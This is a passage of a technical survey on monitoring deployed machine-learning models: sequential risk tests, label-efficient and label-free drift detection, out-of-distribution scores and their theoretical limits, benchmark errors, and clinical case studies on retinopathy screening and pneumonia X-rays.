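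The running average makes the monitor slow to react if the model has worked well for a long time. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 25%, the running risk takes another 500 cases to reach 15%, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, so a user who wants at least 1,000 steps on average must set δ to 0.001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) presents another method, whose expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

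### What the labels cost

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, gives a sense of how many labels this takes. With n labels, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the error rate is the observed rate minus √(ln 20 / 2n). To show that an observed error of 20% really exceeds 15%, this margin must be at most 0.05, so:

n ≥ ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600

A bound that is valid at all times needs more labels. A simple construction divides the 5% chance of error among all future checks, giving check t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), and needs about 3,900 labels. A better construction, tuned to be tightest near the relevant sample size, needs about 800.

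These figures treat the 15% limit as known, but it depends on the source risk, which is also an estimate. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the upper bound from 1,000 source cases was about 2.5 points above the measured error. With that margin, a measured source error of 10% and a tolerance of five points give an alarm threshold of 17.5%. An observed error of 20% is only 2.5 points above this threshold, so even the fixed-time calculation requires about 2,400 labels. Bounds that account for the variance of the losses are tighter than Hoeffding's, which assumes the worst case. Still, a clinic that confirms ten diagnoses a week would wait more than a year for even 600 labels.

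### Adding labels made by another model

A second model can label inputs cheaply, but its mistakes would bias the result. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels to remove this bias. Their estimate at each step is:

R̂ = η × (error on unlabelled inputs, by model-made labels) + (error on labelled inputs, by true labels) − η × (error on labelled inputs, by model-made labels)

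The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose η is 1 and the model-made labels imply a 12% error rate on 1,500 unlabelled inputs. On 100 inputs with true labels, the model-made labels imply a 10% error rate, but the true rate is 16%. The estimate adds this six-point difference to the 12%, giving 18%.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, because its average error cancels out. This requires that the labelled and unlabelled inputs at each step come from the same distribution, that each step has at least one true label, and that η is chosen using only earlier data. As before, the monitor raises an alarm when a time-uniform lower bound exceeds the upper bound on source risk plus the tolerance, and the bound on false alarms is still δ_S + δ_T.

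A good second model reduces the random variation in the estimate, so the lower bound can rise sooner. But a single estimate can now lie between −η and 1 + η instead of between 0 and 1, which loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues show that the method gives earlier alarms only when the reduction in variation outweighs the effect of the wider range.

Each step of the experiments supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. The first experiment gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. The second monitored a small language model as it answered questions, which became harder from step 200.

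| Test | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with model-made labels added | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The gain is modest, at 30 to 40 true labels out of several hundred. An existing monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the photograph test. The quality of the second model affected how early the alarm came. On the question task, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and at step 509 with a small open model. With a fixed η of 1, the small model brought the alarm forward by only a few steps. Zhang and colleagues set the permitted chance of a false alarm at 25% in most experiments, so an organisation that wanted 5% would wait longer for an alarm. In a separate check with a 15% limit, the observed false-alarm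 rate stayed below the limit throughout.

### Monitoring disagreement without labels

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), described in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), uses no labels after deployment. It relies on the fact that many different classifiers fit the same training data about equally well. These classifiers mostly agree on familiar inputs but can disagree on inputs that the training data cover poorly. When they disagree, the deployed model's answer is less trustworthy.

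D3M works in three steps.

1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over output scores instead of one fixed set. The deployed model uses the average prediction.
2. Draw many batches of held-out source inputs. For each batch, sample K alternative sets of predictions from the last layer, find the share of inputs on which each differs from the deployed model, and record the largest share.
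3. Compute the same maximum for each batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is at or above the (1 − α) quantile of the recorded values, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate.

The third step does not require the training data, which is useful to a hospital that buys a model from a company that cannot share patient records.

The theory covers an idealised version of D3M with two possible outcomes and assumes that the true relation between input and outcome has not changed. D3M therefore cannot detect a pure concept shift, which leaves the disagreement unchanged.

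Even under this assumption, disagreement may rise without a fall in accuracy. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues show that if accuracy falls, some classifier that fits the source data well must disagree with the deployed model more often on the new data, because the true relation between inputs and labels is itself such a classifier. For the converse, that more disagreement implies lower accuracy, they require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε reflects error on the source data, and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between source and target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. But the rate at which two fixed classifiers disagree cannot change by more than κ, so no shift can satisfy the condition. The theorems therefore show that D3M can detect a rise in disagreement, not that it can detect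 a fall in accuracy.

D3M's false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the amount of training data, provided that disagreement has not risen for any classifier that fits the source data. If the maximum disagreement is higher on the target data than on the source data, D3M detects this with high probability given enough new inputs. But if disagreement rises for one classifier while the maximum over all of them does not, the detection rate is only on the order of α, and more data does not help. This case is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

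The main experiments used three datasets on which accuracy was known to fall: heart-disease records from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 (a newly collected version of CIFAR-10), and Camelyon17 (microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals). The table gives detection rates for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, with α at 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

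| Monitor | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38%, 25%, 69% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
| Detectron | 24%, 57%, 82% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Black box shift detection | 13%, 22%, 46% | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 15%, 51%, 98% | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the old-versus-new classifier raised alarms at a rate below α, the false-alarm rate allowed when nothing has changed, while both disagreement methods detected most of the harmful batches of 50 inputs. On heart disease data, D3M's detection rate with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. D3M needs careful tuning because one of its settings can raise both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to 100%.

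A monitor that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score in this table, so results on harmless shifts matter as much as results on harmful ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. They trained on patients from before 2018 and tested on later half-years. Accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. D3M did detect the change when they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, which lowered accuracy. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one harmless shift.

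### A test for tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. A user supplies a table of past cases with outcomes, plus some new rows, and the network predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Most disagreement methods need a model trained for the specific task, so they do not transfer easily to these networks. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, a method developed for these networks.

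CALD sets aside some labelled source cases as an anchor. It then briefly retrains the last part of the network to predict the anchor outcomes correctly while changing its earlier predictions on the new batch. If the new inputs resemble the anchor, changing those predictions also makes the anchor predictions worse. If the new inputs are very different, the network can do both, and the anchor loss ends up lower. CALD repeats the procedure on 50 source batches and raises an alarm if the anchor loss for the new batch is below the 5% quantile of the anchor losses for the source batches.

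The false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%, if the new batch comes from the source distribution. This bound does not apply when the distribution has changed harmlessly. It also does not cover the main results, because Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues chose the learning rate using data they knew had shifted, although a fixed rate performed similarly on average. They also prove that the anchor loss will be lower under a sufficiently severe shift, but this second theorem's condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it.

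Tests of CALD used 14 datasets in batches of 128 inputs, and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. With TabICL, CALD detected an average of 95% of harmful batches, with at least 99% on six of the seven harmful datasets and 71% on the seventh, heart disease. On the seven harmless datasets, it raised false alarms on an average of 43% of batches, including every batch of the bank-marketing and diabetes-readmission data. Tracking the network's highest predicted probability gave the same average detection rate, with false alarms on 55% of harmless batches, so CALD's advantage over this much simpler monitor is fairly small.

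Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues also explain why false alarms are hard to avoid. If the relation between input and outcome is fixed, accuracy changes only when inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. A monitor without labels cannot identify that region, so it also reacts to movement elsewhere. Their method is not meant to cover label shift, concept shift or engineering errors.

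### A changed population or a broken data pipeline

Engineering errors are common, and they can look just like a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, and more of them are then likely to leave. But the software that matches users to their listening records may instead have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, which doesn't change how likely users are to leave. The model receives similar inputs in both cases.

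Assuming the wrong cause of a shift can make a performance estimate worse than no estimate. Leest and colleagues simulated a population change and a recording fault, and compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed leavers and false predictions of leaving. Importance weighting reweights old cases on the assumption that the population has changed, as under covariate shift. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old outcomes, which suits a recording fault. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

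| True cause | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The proposed method reproduces both the data fault and the population shift on old data with known outcomes. If records show that matching now fails for 30% of users, the method blanks the affected fields in 30% of the old cases. It then reweights those cases to match the current population, using only variables that the fault did not affect, and measures the model's performance. To estimate the benefit of a repair, it repeats the test without the fault and compares the results. Across 12 public datasets with simulated missing data, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change.

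In a 12-week simulation of the streaming service with five faults, the size of a fault did not reliably indicate how much fixing it would help. In week 6, matching failed for a substantial share of users, but fixing it would have helped little, while correcting a wrong table of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. Nothing the method reproduced from the recorded inputs explained the fall, and the true outcomes took 37 days to arrive. Because all the faults were simulated, and the method was told which ones were present in the main experiments, its value in a working company is still unknown.

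The cause determines who has to act. If listeners have changed, the model's team may need to retrain or recalibrate it. If the matching has failed, data engineers need to repair it, and retraining the model could make matters worse. A model retrained on the faulty records would learn that many users with zero listening stay subscribed, and its predictions would be wrong again once the engineers fixed the fault.

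When one company builds the model and another runs it, these jobs may fall to different organisations. The developer can retrain the model but may see only the finished inputs, which show zero both for a user who stopped listening and for one whose records went missing. Telling the two apart requires a log of whether each match succeeded, which usually only the organisation running the pipeline can keep.

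## Judging a single input: an image classifier shown animals it never learned

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how familiar each input is, one at a time, rather than testing a whole batch. The system rejects a low-scoring input or passes it to a person. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that safety authorities such as EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, stress the practical need for such detectors.

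Noise, a new camera or a cartoon style changes how an image looks but not its correct label. But when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs receives an image of an airplane, none of its labels is correct. Much of the research on OOD detection concerns such unknown classes. Below, "foreign" images come from classes the network never learned, and "familiar" images come from classes it did learn.

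### Three ways to score an image

Most of an image classifier turns the image x into a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, called its features e(x). The last layer turns the features into one number for each class k, the logit f_k(x). The softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x)), summing over all classes j

The simplest familiarity score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability:

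s(x) = max over k of p(k | x)

The energy score also takes account of how large the logits are:

s(x) = log Σ exp(f_k(x)), summing over all classes k

Suppose a network that separates cars from trucks gives one image logits of 10 and 5, and gives another image logits of 5 and 0. The maximum softmax probability is 99.3% for both, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy scores are 10.0 and 5.0, so the second image counts as much less familiar. A pickup that resembles both classes might get logits of 10 and 10. Its maximum softmax probability is only 50%, but its energy score of 10.7 is the highest of the three.

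Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. For each class c, the developer computes the average features μ_c of the training images. The developer also computes a covariance matrix V, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class, with a minus sign so that higher still means more familiar:

s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

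The matrix V sets the scale for each feature. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 within each class, and another, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 1. A difference of 5 from the class average adds 0.25 to the distance in the first feature and 25 in the second.

The developer needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Researchers usually set it at the score that 95% of familiar images exceed, then report the share of foreign images that also exceed it and are therefore missed detections. AUROC here is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random foreign one.

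A user can't work out from either figure how many refusals will be justified, because that also depends on how common foreign images are. If 100 of 10,000 images are foreign, a detector that catches 40% of foreign images and wrongly refuses 5% of familiar ones will refuse 40 foreign images and 495 familiar ones.

### Dogs among cats, airplanes and trucks

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to these scores will make them reliable. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

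The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Training rewards features that separate the learned classes, and nothing in this training set rewarded a feature that separates cats from dogs. Fur might be enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, but dogs have fur too. If two images have the same features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both. This includes maximum softmax probability and energy, because the logits they use are also computed from the features.

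A classifier with only three classes is easy to fault, since distinguishing a hundred breeds of dog would require much finer features. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a photo collection with 1,000 classes.

### The oracle experiment

The researchers used four ImageNet networks and three sets of foreign images: ImageNet-OOD, whose classes come from a larger version of ImageNet; Textures, which contains images of surface patterns; and iNaturalist, which contains images of living things. For each combination of network and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from foreign features using labelled examples of both. A real detector has no such examples, so the oracle's AUROC on held-out images estimates the best that any score computed from those features could achieve.

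This let them split the error of Mahalanobis distance (the gap between its AUROC and 1) into parts. The oracle's error comes from indistinguishable features, as with the cats and dogs. To find the part due to irrelevant features, they applied principal component analysis to familiar and foreign images together and kept the number of components (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. The improvement in AUROC over using all the features is the error that irrelevant features cause.

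Suppose, for illustration, that the AUROC is 0.75 with all features, 0.87 with the best components and 0.92 for the oracle. The total error is 0.25, of which 0.08 comes from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant features and 0.05 from other causes.

In the real experiment, choosing the best components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, doing so closed almost the whole gap to the oracle. But the choice requires foreign images, and components chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding Textures and iNaturalist images.

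Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the same problem on 17 networks. Some researchers fit a detector to one half of a foreign dataset and test it on the other half. Lee and Kang compared this with fitting a detector to other foreign datasets and testing it on one it had never seen, which is closer to real use. Their baseline, VarRatio, compares an image's distance from the nearest class with the variance of its distances from all classes, and needs no foreign images. The table gives average AUROC.

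| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no fitting | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear fit to all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that scored best in the usual test did worse than an unfitted one when the foreign images came from a new source, because it had mostly learned to recognise a particular dataset. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate test scores in this way.

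The oracle experiment used a linear oracle, which might miss a curved boundary between familiar and foreign features, so its error is not strictly the lowest possible. But when Lee and Kang replaced their linear fit with a neural network, the same-dataset AUROC on ImageNet rose only from 0.989 to 0.991, which suggests that curved boundaries add little.

### Why an uncertain label is not evidence of a foreign input

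Maximum softmax probability measures how clearly the network prefers one known label to the others. It can be low for an ambiguous image of a familiar animal, and high for an animal the network never learned if that animal strongly resembles a single known class.

Li and colleagues found that a network can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network spreads its probability among them. Scores based on uncertainty separated ImageNet images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks. ImageNet networks were similarly confident about pictures of striped patterns, and every uncertainty score Li and colleagues tried did about as well as chance on them.

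When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of foreign images across 14 networks and three foreign datasets. Energy and two similar scores also accepted over 60% of foreign images on average.

They report a similar failure in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. This example is weaker than the others because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples does no harm if the model labels them correctly.

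### Larger models, outlier exposure and generative models

Larger networks with more training data detect foreign images better. On ImageNet-OOD, the energy score accepted 78% of foreign images with a ResNet-50 and 47% with the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of internet images. Li and colleagues find this improvement slow. Even with the largest DINOv2, indistinguishable features caused an error of more than 5 percentage points, and existing scores remained well below the oracle. Some of the improvement in other large models may come from prior exposure, since several were trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images.

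Outlier exposure adds foreign images to the training data. The network learns to label familiar images correctly and to give every class equal probability on the outliers:

loss = (average labelling loss on familiar images) + α × (average loss on outliers, with equal probabilities as the target)

The weight α sets how much the outliers count in training. In a test on CIFAR-10, training with outliers improved detection on most foreign datasets but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. Li and colleagues consider this a bad tradeoff where users want a model to handle images from a new hospital rather than refuse them.

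Adding a separate "unknown" class had a similar limitation. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. The network assigned bottles and cans to that class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Another approach measures disagreement among models that all fit the training data, as D3M does for batches. Li and colleagues object that such models agree more as the training data grow, even though foreign images still exist. In their experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, this method got worse at detecting foreign images with more training data.

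How likely an image is to be foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the image under the source distribution. Generative models seem better suited to the task because they estimate p(x), but a detector that refuses images with a low p(x) does not account for p(x | foreign).

Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is far more likely to be foreign. Ranking inputs by this density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while treating larger numbers as more likely to be foreign gives 0.92. A bad model centred far to the left of 0 would produce the better ranking, because its density falls as the inputs get larger.

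They found the same conflict in practice. When they deliberately made a model of ImageNet features less accurate, it became better at detecting foreign images. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on Textures.

### What defenders of OOD detection answer

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik agree that density alone fails but defend likelihood ratios as a principled method. This matches the formula Li and colleagues give. But the ratio requires a model of the foreign inputs or a stand-in for one, and a poor stand-in could favour one kind of foreign input over another.

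Another approach is to use better features. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2's features detect images outside the classifier's known classes well without further training, and that simply retraining the network on the known classes makes detection worse. Using such features would help with the cat-and-dog problem, since a network trained on a vast range of images has probably learned features that separate cats from dogs. However, *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested detectors built on CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, on industrial photographs of almonds. It concludes that such models are not a universal solution, because they fail on specialised images outside their own training data.

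A detector that is unreliable by itself can also be useful. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added out-of-distribution detectors to a safety classifier for language models and raised the share of unfamiliar failures it caught from 39% to 45% (*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*). The value of such a gain depends on how much trouble the extra false alarms cause.

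Results also vary greatly between fields. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, covers 264 settings. Every detector that used no foreign examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

### What the learnability theorems rule out

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the familiar and foreign distributions can be anything at all, no algorithm trained only on familiar examples is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as it gets more of them.

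Suppose half of the familiar photographs are sharp and half are blurry. In one deployment all the foreign photographs are blurry, and in another they are all sharp. A detector that ranks sharp photographs as more familiar has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first deployment and 0.25 in the second. The opposite ranking swaps these scores. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which ranking to use.

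The familiar and foreign photographs overlap in this example, but a detector might not be learnable even if they didn't. Fang and colleagues prove that for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but CIFAR-10's format allows 256 to the power of 3,072 different images, far more than any training set could cover. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

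*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result. A lack of overlap between familiar and foreign inputs does not make detection learnable, even if the detector can take any form and use any number of familiar examples. If a share α of inputs is foreign, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every case. With 10% foreign inputs, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

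They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. No number of training examples fixed in advance can guarantee a low error if there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that can be divided into familiar and foreign in every possible way, and if the probability within each region can be spread in any way.

Detection becomes possible when the developer can safely assume more about the inputs:

| Assumption | Learnable with enough examples? | Can the number be fixed in advance? |
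|---|---|---|
| Familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of familiar or foreign inputs changes gradually, at a known rate | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it contains every point between any two of its points) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
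| As above, and the familiar inputs have a density, so they cannot pile up on the region's edge | Yes | No |

When a gap separates familiar inputs from foreign ones, an intuitive method is to accept any input that lies within the gap's width of a training example. No foreign input can be that close. Suppose inputs are single numbers, the familiar ones lie in a range of length 100, and the gap is more than 2. If we divide the range into 50 intervals of length 2, the method can refuse a familiar input only when its interval contains no training example. About 1,840 training examples are enough to keep the expected share of familiar inputs refused below 1%.

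The number of examples needed grows very quickly with the number of features. With ten features instead of one, the same division gives 50¹⁰ cells, or nearly 100 million billion, and image networks use hundreds of features. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. This is plausible when the unfamiliar images look nothing like those the network learned, but it is much less reassuring when a network that has learned cats is shown dogs.

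### Errors in the benchmarks

Some apparent failures of detectors are mistakes in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but memos were one of the classes in the training data and the detector's record of familiar documents included them, so the detector was right to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911.

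When this error is present, a classifier given the correct labels separates the supposedly foreign class almost perfectly, while every ordinary detector does badly. In a controlled trial, a check for this pattern identified 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated tests and raised one false alarm on 32 clean ones. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of datasets. Only one pair, already known to be difficult, raised an alarm, so this error does not explain the generally poor results. On clean tests, the classifiers with labels still did much better than the detectors without them, as in the oracle experiment.

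Benchmarks can also count foreign images as familiar. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) identifies 655 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, but is labelled as an electric ray. An ordinary benchmark would penalise a detector for refusing these 655 photographs. When the researchers used them as foreign images instead, every combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of them at the usual threshold. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet, the best accepted 64%.

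### A check for one known fault: image quality in Thai eye clinics

Unsuitable inputs are easier to detect when the developer knows in advance which fault to look for. Blurred and dark photographs are easy to collect, so the developer can train a classifier to recognise them, just as the oracle learned from examples of both groups. Carmakers can similarly test for a camera that is dirty or dazzled by bright light. But such a check covers only the fault it was built to detect, so a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar eye disease could pass it.

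Google used an image-quality check in a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses in Thai clinics photographed the back of each patient's eye, and the system rejected photographs below its quality standard without grading them. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use in 11 clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%.

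Bad lighting was a major cause of the poor photographs. A dark room widens the pupil, which makes a good photograph easier to take, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken, so poor photographs were normal there. The check correctly flagged photographs that did not meet the system's requirements, but the nurses could do little to improve them.

When the system refused an image, the nurses had to retake the photograph while other patients waited. Some were frustrated when it refused images they felt able to read themselves. Patients whose images remained ungradable had to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for this reason. The researchers later changed the procedure so that eye specialists could review refused images with the patient's medical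 records before deciding on a referral.

A looser standard would have spared some patients the journey, but the system would then have graded more photographs that it might not grade accurately. The developer chose the standard, while nurses and patients bore most of the burden of each refusal.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports results from a deep-learning system at nine Thai clinics. Among 7,651 patients, the system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, while retina specialists who read the same images detected 84.8%. It correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without the condition, and the specialists cleared 95.5%. The programme referred 31.5% of patients for suspected disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

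## Testing whether a learned relation holds across sites: pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

A model can be wrong about a sharp, ordinary-looking X-ray if the relation it learned between image and disease holds only where its developer collected the data. Testing for this requires outcomes from at least two environments (sites, periods or settings that each supply a batch of data). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran such a test with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems.

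The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120 of the images, and 1.2% of them had a pneumonia label. Mount Sinai Hospital supplied 42,396, of which 34.2% had the label, and the Indiana University hospital network supplied 3,807, of which 1.0% (39 images) had it. The researchers trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUROC of each neural network on images not used to train it.

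| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The network trained on images from both scored 0.931 on the combined test images but only 0.815 at Indiana. Oddly, it also scored far below 0.931 when tested on the NIH or Mount Sinai images alone.

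### How the hospital became a shortcut

AUROC measures how often a score ranks an image with pneumonia above one without. In the combined test set, about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without it came from NIH. Knowing only which hospital took each image is therefore enough to rank roughly 73% of pairs correctly. Guessing on pairs from the same hospital brings the AUROC to about 0.86. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images using only each hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.861.

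A network can use the same rule if it can recognise the hospital from the image. A network trained to do this correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

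This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but isn't what its users want it to detect. The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so a network that recognised the hospital could raise or lower its estimate a great deal from that alone. This improves predictions on a mixture of the two hospitals' images, but it doesn't help a doctor at either one tell which patients have pneumonia. At a third hospital, an image that resembled Mount Sinai's would get a high score for no medical reason.

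Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. To separate the effect of the pneumonia rates from these other differences, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only how those cases were split between the hospitals varied.

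| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUROC, combined test images | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did in the internal test, but its performance at Indiana did not improve. Performance there may have fallen from 0.732 to 0.641, but this is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap and the reported significance tests compare internal with external results, not the Indiana results with each other.

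The problem remains when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network classified 6,254 portable test scans by whether they were taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and it made no errors. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed the difference in equipment only after looking through the images by hand.

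### Comparing two signs at two sites

An invariance check tests whether a relation is the same in every environment. Suppose two hospitals, A and B, record whether each X-ray shows a lung opacity (a cloudy area) and whether it has a certain scanner mark. At both hospitals, 70% of patients with an opacity have pneumonia. Among patients whose X-ray has the mark, 60% have pneumonia at hospital A and 20% at hospital B. Only the relation between opacity and pneumonia passes the check.

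With 200 marked images from each site, the standard error of the difference in rates is about 4.5 percentage points, so a 40-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who pooled the two sites would see only that 40% of marked images show pneumonia, with no sign that neither hospital's rate is close to 40%.

Checking signs one at a time is not always enough. A relation can look unstable only because the comparison leaves out another sign. For example, the rate of pneumonia among marked images could differ between the sites only because marked images show an opacity more often at site A. Finding out whether this is the case requires testing combinations of signs.

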